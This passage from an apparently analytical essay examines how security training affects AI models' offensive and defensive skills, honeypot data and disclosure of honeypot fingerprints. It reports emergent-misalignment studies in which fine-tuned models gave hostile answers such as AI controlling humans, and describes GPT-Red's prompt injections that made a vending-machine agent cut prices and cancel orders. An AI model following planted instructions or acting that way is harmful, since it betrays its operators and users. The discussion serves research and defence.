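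Foundation-Sec still has offensive knowledge despite this choice. Its security knowledge came from the earlier stage, and later training on ordinary conversation would be unlikely to remove it. Assessing the risk of such a model would require examining the data from every training stage.

Tests of security knowledge may not reveal a model's purpose either. DeepHat, formerly called WhiteRabbitNeo, is an openly offensive model. Its makers removed its restrictions and adapted it for tasks such as writing exploits. When Weerawardhena and colleagues asked several models to match flaws to their underlying weaknesses, DeepHat got 66% right, about the same as two versions of Primus, a general security model trained partly on threat reports.

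### Can security data make a model less safe?

Training on security data can also change which requests a model will answer. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained seven open models on almost 55,000 examples about subjects such as malware and phishing. The training improved the models' knowledge of security but reduced their resistance to misuse. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection dropped from 0.95 to 0.15.

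Many of the examples looked like malicious requests with helpful answers, so the models may have learned that such requests were acceptable. In a later experiment, the same researchers added explicit safety precautions to the examples, and the models stayed about as safe as before or became safer. So security knowledge alone probably did not cause the problem.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant provided insecure code without saying so. The trained model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should control humans.

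The researchers then changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The code in the answers was the same, but a model trained on the revised examples did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This is probably because the original examples showed a model secretly harming its user, while the revised ones showed it fulfilling a legitimate request.

Other researchers have since produced the same kind of misbehaviour with training data unrelated to code or security. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a very small model.

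These experiments matter to a company that trains its own security assistant. Training examples that describe attacks should make clear why the user is asking, and the company should test the finished model for safety as well as accuracy. The effect on criminals is probably smaller. They can already download models that rarely refuse, as Flores and colleagues did with little difficulty, and refusing less often does not make a model better at carrying out attacks.

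### What honeypot logs could add

CyberFactory used records of flaws and repairs rather than honeypot logs. A CVE entry describes a weakness, and a threat report usually gives an edited account of an attack, but a good honeypot log shows every command in order, including mistakes, pauses and attempts to recover. It may also capture a new exploit before anyone has published a description of the flaw.

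The order of actions in a log could be valuable for training. OpenAegis learned from complete records of a model trying something, reading the result and trying again. A log from a high-interaction honeypot has a similar form. Unlike records of individual flaws, it might teach a model what intruders do after they break in, such as which files they open first or how they look for other machines.

The logs would be difficult to use. Most visits to an exposed honeypot are repetitive automated scans, so useful sessions may be rare. The logs also record what an intruder typed but not why, whereas runs in CyberFactory can include the teacher's reasoning.

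Fake results could be an even bigger problem. Yang and colleagues could verify each training run because they had a real program to test, but a honeypot may report success for a command that did nothing, as Cowrie does with bogus software packages. A model trained on such sessions might learn that commands work when they don't. Someone could check the commands on a real machine, but it might then be easier to generate new attacks there and record those.

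For some purposes, attackers also have better public sources than honeypot logs. Ullah and colleagues released the full records of their agents' work on CVE-Genie, including conversations, exploits and checking programs, partly so that others could use them to improve smaller models. These records show how to turn a description of a flaw into a tested attack. A honeypot log would add most where such records are weakest, especially on how real intruders behave inside a network.

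Honeypot logs could also be used to train a model to recognise honeypots. They record the decoy's replies as well as the intruder's commands, including any default messages, implausible files and commands that succeed when they should fail. If the dataset is labelled as honeypot traffic, an attacker could combine it with records from real servers and train a model to tell them apart. Deleting the decoy's address would not prevent this, because the replies would still contain the identifying details. An attacker might gain more from learning which machines to avoid than from copying the intruders in the log, many of whom did not realise they were attacking a decoy.

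## Do defensive and offensive skills grow together in one model?

Training a model to defend could help attackers even if the company keeps its logs and datasets private. To repair a flaw, a model has to work out how the program goes wrong, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. If defensive training also improves attacking skill, anyone who can use the model may have access to both skills. Attack and defence scores have generally risen together in recent models, but no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of defensive training.

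### How to measure transfer

Suppose researchers train one copy of a model on defensive tasks, such as repairing flaws and writing detection rules, and give a second copy the same amount of general training, such as ordinary programming. They then test both copies on attack tasks that neither has seen.

Let O₀ be the original model's score on the attack tasks, O_D the score after defensive training, and O_G the score after general training. Then:

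- transfer from defensive training = O_D − O₀
- gain from general training = O_G − O₀
- extra gain from defensive training = (O_D − O₀) − (O_G − O₀) = O_D − O_G

The extra gain matters most to a developer who would have trained the model further anyway. Suppose the original model solves 20% of the attack tasks, the defensively trained copy 32%, and the generally trained copy 29%. Defensive training raised the score by 12 points, but general training raised it by 9, so the extra gain is only 3 points. If the generally trained copy had reached 35%, the extra gain would be −3, and defensive training would have produced a weaker attacker than general training.

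The same comparison on defensive tests shows how much the training improved defense. If the defensively trained copy repaired 50% of flaws and the other copy 40%, the training would have raised repair skill by ten percentage points and attacking skill by three.

The result depends on what the researchers count as general training. Programming probably improves hacking more than essay writing does, so the extra gain from defensive training would look smaller if the comparison copy were trained on programming. The researchers also have to turn off any safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack would score badly whatever its skill. The defensive training has to leave out attack tasks. Yang and colleagues' training of OpenAegis would not qualify, because it included triggering flaws.

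Scores that rise together across several models are much weaker evidence that training one skill improves the other, because each new model is usually trained with more computing power and better data than the last. Children's reading and arithmetic scores both rise with age, but this does not show that reading lessons teach arithmetic.

### Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 for defence

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to a real example. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that a small research team worked on the model's ability to find flaws in code, repair them, and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

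The model still did much better than its predecessors on tests that resemble attacks. One of these, Cybench, consists of challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break the security of a prepared system or file to recover hidden text. With ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, while Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9%. Sonnet 4.5 also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of CyberGym's programs with one attempt at each, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. With 30 attempts, it found them in more than a third.

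These gains can't be credited to the defensive work alone, because the general training also changed. Anthropic published no scores for a version of Sonnet 4.5 without the security work. It also describes Claude's earlier hacking skills as byproducts of making a generally useful assistant.

The security work also covered skills that attackers use. Both attackers and defenders need to find flaws, and CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying it had focused on "basic penetration testing" as well. Cybench may therefore have measured some of the skills the team had set out to improve.

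Repairing flaws is the most clearly defensive of these skills and the one with the least evidence. Claude judged 15% of Sonnet 4.5's repairs to be equivalent to those written by people. The true success rate was probably higher, since there is often more than one good way to repair a flaw. But Anthropic gave no score for an earlier model, so we can't tell how much Sonnet 4.5's repair skill improved or how much its attacking skill improved alongside it.

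Anthropic credits the security work with helping Sonnet 4.5 match or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released only two months earlier. The result is some evidence that targeted training helped, but newer, cheaper models often match older ones for other reasons.

### Mythos Preview and the gap between finding and exploiting flaws

Claude Mythos Preview became highly skilled at cyberattacks, although Anthropic does not describe training it for that purpose. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute this skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

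Anthropic asked the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other protections, so these were not attacks on a complete browser.

Other tests gave similar results. Carlini and colleagues ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest grade was level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, in ten fully patched programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the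 intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's skills are better established than their cause. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently and also found it a step up from earlier models, at a time when such skills were already improving quickly. But outside testers can't tell from a finished model which part of its training was responsible. Anthropic says it did not "explicitly" train these skills, but the general training data could still have included a great deal of security material. Training on large amounts of public code presumably exposes a model to many flaws and their repairs.

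If Anthropic's explanation is right, general training alone can produce a very capable attacker. Developers who left out defensive training would then still face the danger, and would lose whatever extra defensive skill that training provides.

The improvement was also uneven. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. But it could exploit hardly any of the flaws it found in the browser's JavaScript engine. The model was therefore already very useful to people repairing Firefox, but much less useful to anyone who wanted a finished attack.

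Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, examined this gap in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 security tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had made a comparable leap in finding flaws. Existing tests of that skill were too easy to show differences between the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla had fixed 22 flaws after a scan with Opus 4.6, and that Mythos then identified 271 in a later version.

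Part of the increase may have come from more searching. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Most software has been checked less thoroughly than curl, so this result probably understates what the model can do elsewhere. But Epoch AI's caution seems justified, since the number of flaws found depends on the amount of searching as well as the model's skill.

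Exploitation skill also helps defenders, because a model that can exploit a suspected flaw can show that the flaw is real and how serious it is. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would be safer to release, but its users would have to do more of that checking themselves.

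Microsoft's CTI-REALM is the only explicitly defensive test in Epoch AI's index. In it, a model reads threat reports and writes rules for detecting the attacks they describe. With so few defensive tests, researchers can measure how quickly models are learning to attack but have little basis for saying whether their defensive skills are keeping up.

### Holding back attacking skill

In April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview's restricted release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to hold back hacking skill while other skills improved. It did not explain how it tried to do this.

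Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering. Its scores on two cyber tests, however, were close to Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the flaws in CyberGym, and Epoch AI gives 74% for Opus 4.6. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 produced a full exploit in three of 250 trials (1.2%), while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's outside reading of Anthropic's evaluation, also concludes that the two models had similar cyber skills.

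It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate, because Anthropic has not published scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without these efforts. Security skill may simply have improved more slowly than programming skill. The word "experimented" also leaves open how well the efforts worked.

Later models make the picture more complicated. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the document that reports its safety tests, compares three models on general ability and security. All the security scores below come from tests with the safeguards turned off:

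| Model | General capability index | CyberGym flaws reproduced | ExploitBench score, out of 16 | Firefox trials with a full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 73.1% | 3.66 | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 78.8% | 5.45 | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 83.1% | 9.90 | 70.8% |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives a point for each of 16 abilities that an attacker gains on the way to full control. The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary widely. Mythos Preview reproduced only slightly more CyberGym flaws than Opus 4.8 but produced eight times as many full Firefox exploits.

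A modest general improvement could cause a jump like this because an exploit, like a long attack, takes many steps, and small gains at each step compound. With ten steps, raising the chance of completing each one from 78% to 97% would raise the overall success rate from about 8% to 74%, similar to the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. A sudden rise in a model's success at exploitation therefore doesn't prove that its developer trained for it.

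Claude Opus 5 gives better evidence that defensive and offensive skills don't always grow together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on many general tests and beat it on some. Opus 5 was also better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, but it was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

If general ability fully determined exploitation skill, two models this similar should have been closer in that skill. The general tests may have missed an ability that exploitation requires, or a difference in training may have affected the models' exploitation skill. Anthropic says only that Opus 5 was a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks. The comparison shows that a model can be excellent at programming and still lag at exploitation, but it doesn't show how a developer could deliberately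 produce such a model.

An AI developer can also leave the skill in the model and block its use. With Anthropic's safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced only 1.0% of the CyberGym flaws instead of 78.8%, and neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 made any progress on the Firefox exploits. These safeguards are classifiers that detect signs of misuse. Anthropic intends them to block exploit development by default and allow vulnerability detection, but CyberGym falls between the two because a model has to trigger each flaw. The safeguards could therefore block a software developer who wants to reproduce a flaw before repairing it, as well as an attacker.

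### Contests that score both attack and defence

Most security tests give a model only one role. In an attack-and-defence contest, each team protects its own machine while trying to break into an identical machine run by the other team. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) used 23 of these contests to compare the two skills. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4, and each contest lasted 15 minutes.

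Defenders seemed to have a clear advantage only when success meant repairing at least one flaw. They did this in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained access in 28.3%. Because a repair is little use if it breaks the service, the researchers also measured how often defenders repaired a flaw and kept the service fully available. That success rate was 23.9%, and it fell to 15.2% when they required that no attacker got in.

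The researchers did not make the definition of a successful attack stricter in the same comparison. Their records show what would have happened if they had:

| Role | What counts as success | Successful teams, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Gaining any access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attack | Capturing an ordinary user's protected file | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attack | Capturing the administrator's protected file | 1 | 2.2% |
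| Defence | Repairing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence | Repairing a flaw and keeping the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence | Meeting both conditions and preventing all access | 7 | 15.2% |

Either side can look much stronger, depending on how success is defined. If an attack counts only when it captures a protected file, defenders who keep their service running lead 23.9% to 13.0%. If any access counts and defenders have to prevent all of it, attackers lead 28.3% to 15.2%.

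Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between gaining access and either of the stricter kinds of defence, but with only 46 teams, this does not show that the skills were equal. When defenders had to keep the service available, the results were compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for defence to a 22-point advantage for attack.

The roles were also unequal, because defenders started with full administrator access to their own machine while attackers received only an address. The short time limit probably hurt attackers more, since a complete break-in takes several steps. Under the strictest definition of defence, defenders also got credit when the attacker failed to find a flaw. People sometimes had to redirect the agents.

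The paper argues that its results challenge the belief that AI favours attackers, and it urges defenders to adopt open-source security AI. Its lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the framework they tested, so they have an interest in that advice. However, they also reported a finding that did not favour their product, which was that the apparent defensive advantage largely disappeared under realistic conditions.

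The contests do not measure transfer, because researchers tested one model at one point in its development. Running them before and after defensive training would be a good way to measure it. Each version would have to play against the same fixed opponent, because a model that improved at both roles might win against a copy of itself only as often as before.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

If defensive and offensive knowledge were stored separately, a developer could train a model on both and then remove the offensive part. Unlearning methods try to do this by changing a trained model until it can no longer produce certain information. They usually also damage related knowledge that people need for legitimate work.

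Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured this damage mainly in biology, where the same facts can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. They compared several methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and on a broader set about ordinary biology, virology and non-scientific subjects. The results for a version of the Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters were:

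| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Broader questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Training the model to refuse | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Refusal training suppressed the hazardous answers most but also stopped the model from answering many harmless questions. RMU did far less damage, lowering the score on the broader questions by seven points while reducing the hazardous score to about the level of random guessing among four options.

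The loss was larger than that average in virology, the nearest legitimate subject. On virology questions that required written answers, the original model got 34.3% right, compared with 24.7% after RMU and 21.7% after refusal training. RMU also made the model answer hazardous questions wrongly rather than decline them. AI judges found that 13.8% of those responses still contained practical details that could help someone cause harm, compared with 45.0% for the original model.

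Token Inoculation, the researchers' own method, keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model but uses a marker to control access to it. They put the marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, then trained the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker was present and refuse them otherwise. The company running the model never gives the public the marker, and a user who types it still gets a refusal.

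With this method, the model got 29.5% of the written virology questions right, the smallest drop in accuracy of any method in that test. It still refused 30.1% of the questions, a substantial loss for legitimate users. Lee and colleagues also report that the method did better than the alternatives in cybersecurity.

In one study, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones. The researchers varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100% and kept the refusal examples the same. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs), but it suggests that a security model may need to understand attacks to tell a defender's question from an attacker's.

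The method leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Lee and colleagues designed it for models that users can reach only through a company's service. Someone with a copy of the model could retrain it or add the marker directly, so the method offers little protection for models that anyone can download.

Harmful abilities may also be harder to separate from useful ones in security than in biology. Multiple-choice questions test facts, but exploiting a flaw takes a series of actions that depend on how the program responds. A model that can no longer name an attack technique might still work out how to perform it by experimenting. The same action can also serve both attack and defense, since triggering a flaw is the first step in many exploits and a common way to check a repair. An unlearning method for security would therefore need to pass tests on practical tasks, including whether the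 model can still repair flaws, as well as tests of factual recall.

### Self-play and GPT-Red

Self-play training, in which models compete and learn from the results, is the clearest case of defensive work producing an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company used self-play to make its models more resistant to prompt injection.

OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defending models. Each exercise gave GPT-Red control over something the defender would read, such as part of a file, an email or a web page. The two sides received different rewards:

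- GPT-Red received a reward when it caused a valid failure, such as getting the defender to follow a planted instruction.
- The defender received a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

Each defender had to complete its task because otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red's old attacks stopped earning rewards and it had to find new ones, so better defence led directly to better attacks. Using many different defenders also made tricks that worked on only one of them less useful for GPT-Red to learn.

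By the end of training, GPT-Red could defeat nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, including GPT-5.5. In one test, GPT-Red and human testers separately attacked GPT-5.1 in situations that were not in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the situations and the human testers in 13%. OpenAI did not say how much time or how many attempts each side had, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in effort.

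GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

A comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 comes closer to separating the effect of special training from general ability. OpenAI instructed both models to make a programming agent leak private data in ten new situations. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used less text. This suggests that its training gave it some attacking skill that a strong general model lacks. But ten situations is a small sample, and GPT-Red may have been trained from a different model than GPT-5.5.

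The defensive benefits were also large. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol then failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability. However, these figures describe attacks from a model that had finished training, and OpenAI says further self-play has continued to uncover new threats.

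OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for attacking and used separate models as defenders, so it is not an example of transfer in the strict sense. To test for transfer, OpenAI would have to measure whether a defending model, such as GPT-5.6, also became better at writing prompt injections. It has not reported such a test. GPT-Red does show that a project with a purely defensive aim can require building a powerful attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained "malicious capabilities" into GPT-Red, and it keeps the model internal and separate from those it releases. Few outsiders have the computing power to copy the project, which used as much as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind.

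GPT-Red's skill may not extend to breaking into networks. Every attack OpenAI reports targeted an AI model or agent. GPT-Red learned to write text that changes a model's behaviour and to revise it after seeing the response. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a server has to understand how the program handles memory or checks permissions, and persuasive text doesn't affect either. After getting in, the intruder may also have to find other machines, steal credentials and avoid detection. OpenAI did not reward GPT-Red for any of this.

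The two kinds of attack do overlap where a company has given an AI agent access to its systems. An attacker who takes control of such an agent may be able to read files or use credentials without exploiting ordinary software. A model like GPT-Red could also write text to mislead defenders' AI scanners and log-reading assistants.

Self-play on network exercises could produce a network attacker. A developer could adapt Balassone and colleagues' contests to reward one model for gaining access and another for repairing flaws while keeping the service running. The defender would probably improve, but the developer would also have trained a model to break into computers.

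## What should defenders publish, share or withhold?

OpenAI kept GPT-Red inside the company and released the models that GPT-Red had helped harden. People who work on decoys face smaller versions of the same choice. A researcher who discovers a honeypot's fingerprint can publish it, tell only the developer, or keep quiet. A company with a year of honeypot logs has to decide whether to share them.

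The legal scholar Peter Swire described two conflicting intuitions about whether to disclose security details. Nobody expects a military base to reveal where its booby traps are, but a software developer often has to reveal much about a program before other people will trust it. Both intuitions apply to a honeypot, because it is a trap and also a program that other people install on their networks.

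People who favour openness argue that attackers usually already know what defenders would withhold. According to *Fake Honeypots*, attackers became noticeably more aware of honeypots between the 2002 and 2004 editions of the Honeynet Project's book. ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* quotes a warning that attackers now have tools that detect decoys automatically. If attackers already know, secrecy mainly keeps the information from other defenders. For example, the operators whose honeypots Vetterl and Clayton scanned could not have learned from their own logs that a single message gave the honeypots away.

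Open code also lets outsiders find mistakes. Cordeiro and colleagues read the source code of three honeypots, found the flaws they used for sabotage, and reported them to the developers. A criminal could have found the same flaws in the code without reporting them.

The case for restraint starts from the fact that a honeypot works fully only on people who don't recognise it. Publishing a fingerprint therefore harms every deployment that still has it, and a repair may take months to reach most of them. With ordinary software, once a company has repaired a flaw in a server, attackers can't use that flaw to get in, however much they know about it.

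Shared attack tools make this worse. Once someone adds a check for decoys to a popular agent framework, all its users have it, including people who could not have applied a published trick themselves.

A shared decoy check can also give attackers away. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that a single signature can stop a whole botnet, because every infected machine behaves the same way. A decoy check copied into thousands of attacks would be just as uniform, so defenders could set an alert for it, as Thinkst did for honeydet. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect defenders to lose this advantage as agents learn to vary their behaviour.

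### When does disclosure help defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose comparing what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders, counting only what each would not have had anyway.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from each other, whether they can understand it, and what else they need to use it. How much it helps defenders also depends on whether a good solution exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

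Attackers of middling ability gain the most from published knowledge, because the weakest can't use it and the strongest would have found it without help. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers considering a risky publication ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They reject the common defense that someone else would soon have published the same thing, because every researcher could make that argument.

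Their framework explains why security researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the developer. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install patches automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own.

In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only fully effective remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. A honeypot fingerprint is a software flaw, but in practice many honeypots are more like those locks because someone has to replace them by hand.

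Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* adds that disclosure helps defenders more when they are numerous, when nobody can reach them without also informing attackers, and when no authority can make them install a defence. All three conditions hold for free honeypots, whose developers generally don't know who runs them. They apply less to commercial decoys, because a vendor that hosts its customers' decoys can repair them all without a public announcement.

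Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that attackers can use knowledge of a detection system to evade it. They cite Grover, a model that generated fake news articles. Its developers also built a detector for its output, and when they used the detector to filter the articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same, which is a reason not to release one freely. Attackers could reuse much of the knowledge that deception systems produce in a similar way.

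### Fingerprints, logs and attacking models

Fingerprints are easy to discover and are now very easy to use. Anyone can download the Cowrie honeypot and compare it with a real server, so a skilled attacker gains little from a published fingerprint. Less skilled attackers gain more than they did in 2018, when they had to understand the protocol or find someone else's tool to use one. Rouxii's agents needed only an explanation in the prompt and programs to run the probes. AI agents therefore extend the Goldilocks zone to less skilled attackers.

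If somebody still maintains the software, they can fix it, so a researcher should usually tell the developer first and publish once operators have had time to update. Waiting achieves nothing for abandoned software such as Kippo. Its operators mainly need to be told to replace it, which a researcher can do without publishing the test.

A log dataset probably helps fewer attackers. Training a model on one takes money and skill, and groups that have both can record their own attacks. Defensive researchers are short of labelled logs, so publishing the dataset could help them a lot.

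The more immediate danger is that the logs expose the honeypot that produced them. An operator can avoid most of this risk by retiring the honeypot, along with its address and files, before releasing the logs. Other honeypots that give the same replies would still be exposed. The operator could protect those by publishing only the intruders' commands, but a model trained on them could not learn what each command achieved, which would make the data less useful to defenders as well as attackers.

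Releasing a trained attacking model carries the greatest risk of the three. Attackers can use it immediately, even if they could never have paid to train it, and its developer can't take it back once other people have copies. Copies and modified versions of ARTEX, for example, stayed in circulation after it was withdrawn.

Defenders would benefit from testing their systems against such a model, but its developer can give them much of that benefit without releasing the model. OpenAI did this when it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly recommend that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those while withholding the rest.

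### How many attackers already know?

A calculation shows why reasonable people disagree about publishing fingerprints. Suppose a researcher finds a fingerprint in a free honeypot with 1,000 deployments, and the developer can fix it. One capable intruder reaches each deployment over the next year. Let *k* be the share of intruders who already know the fingerprint, *q* the share who will know it after publication, and *u* the share of operators who install the fix.

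Publication saves a honeypot if its operator installs the repair and the intruder would otherwise have recognised it. It exposes a honeypot if the operator does not install the repair and the intruder knows the fingerprint only because of the publication. So:

- honeypots saved = 1,000 × *u* × *k*
- honeypots exposed = 1,000 × (1 − *u*) × (*q* − *k*)

Publication does more good than harm when *k* is greater than (1 − *u*) × *q*.

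Vetterl and Clayton found that 53% of Cowrie deployments included improvements from seven months earlier, so let *u* be 0.53. Suppose a popular attack framework adopts the fingerprint and *q* reaches 0.8.

| Intruders who already know | Honeypots saved | Honeypots exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 329 |
| 30% | 159 | 235 |
| 50% | 265 | 141 |
| 70% | 371 | 47 |

The two effects are equal when about 38% of intruders already know the fingerprint. No one appears to have published a measurement of this share for any honeypot. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about publication, which is easier to justify if most attackers already know the fingerprint than if few do.

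How quickly operators update matters more here than how widely shared frameworks spread fingerprints. The break-even point would rise only from 38% to 47% if every intruder learned the fingerprint after publication, but it would fall to 8% if 90% of operators installed the repair. Shared frameworks also spread attackers' own discoveries, so more intruders may know a fingerprint before any defender publishes it.

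The calculation assumes that operators get the repair only if the researcher publishes. A developer could instead release the repair without explaining what it fixes, which would protect the same honeypots and expose fewer. But anyone can read the changes in open-source software. Pu and colleagues' agent triggered many Linux flaws using only the patches. A fingerprint may be easier to recover, since an attacker can run the old and new versions and compare their replies.

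### Decoys that survive publication

Defenders can avoid much of this dilemma by building decoys that still work when attackers know the design. Similarly, modern encryption methods can be public as long as the key stays secret.

A 2004 mailing-list exchange about secrecy in software suggests that defenders should keep a decoy's secret on a system they control. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) objected to Swire that an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't possible when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has only limited access to it.

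An attacker can test a downloaded copy of a honeypot indefinitely, so attackers will eventually discover anything that is the same in every copy. Testing a live honeypot is riskier because each attempt may raise an alert. Defenders should therefore rely on secrets that exist only in the live deployment.

Defenders can give each deployment its own keys, accounts, files and machine names. If the software picks machine names from a list of 50, an attacker who downloads it has the whole list. Names based on the organisation's real systems are harder to predict from outside. Unique names do not hide a protocol error, so this approach works best when a real server program handles the connection, as in Vetterl and Clayton's modified version of OpenSSH.

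Defenders can also change their decoys so that an attacker's information goes out of date. If a company replaces a random third of its decoys each week, only about 20% of the entries on a four-week-old list of decoys will still be correct. The changes have to look normal, because real payroll servers don't disappear every few weeks. Replacement doesn't remove a fingerprint that every new decoy shares.

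Honeytokens can hold up especially well after their design is published, because knowing how decoy keys work doesn't reveal which keys are decoys. Thinkst's free Amazon keys lost this protection because many of them came from the same few accounts. A company can avoid sharing this weakness with others by issuing decoy keys from its own accounts.

### Telling attackers that decoys exist

A company can announce that it uses decoys without saying where they are. This gives away much less than revealing their locations, and it may keep attackers out. Experiments with warned attackers suggest that it could also slow down both people and AI agents.

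The UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran a pilot with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers of deception products. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of organisations preferred not to advertise their decoys, although the centre cited evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know a company has them.

Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance* describes a customer, Cresta, whose security team told hired testers that it had deployed canaries. Cresta reported that the testers doubled the length of their engagement. This is one case, described by a company that sells canaries, and nobody knows how long the same testers would have taken without the warning.

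An announcement also makes attackers harder to study, because those who stay away leave no records. A company protecting its own network would usually accept that.

Defenders might even benefit from a published honeypot fingerprint by putting it on real servers. *Fake Honeypots* explains that attackers avoid honeypots because monitoring exposes their methods, which many guard closely. An attacker who relied on the fingerprint would therefore skip those servers. Tracebit's fake security report had a similar effect on AI agents. The trick would work less well if attackers learned defenders were using it.

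### Disclosure in practice

Cordeiro and colleagues emailed the developers of all three honeypots before publishing Rouxii, and the results differed widely.

Cowrie's developers repaired the flaw that froze a session and strengthened the filter on outgoing connections. Both changes were in the main version of the code when the paper appeared, but the latest numbered release the researchers had tested, 3.0.12, was still vulnerable. Operators who had installed that release were therefore exposed to a flaw that anyone could read about.

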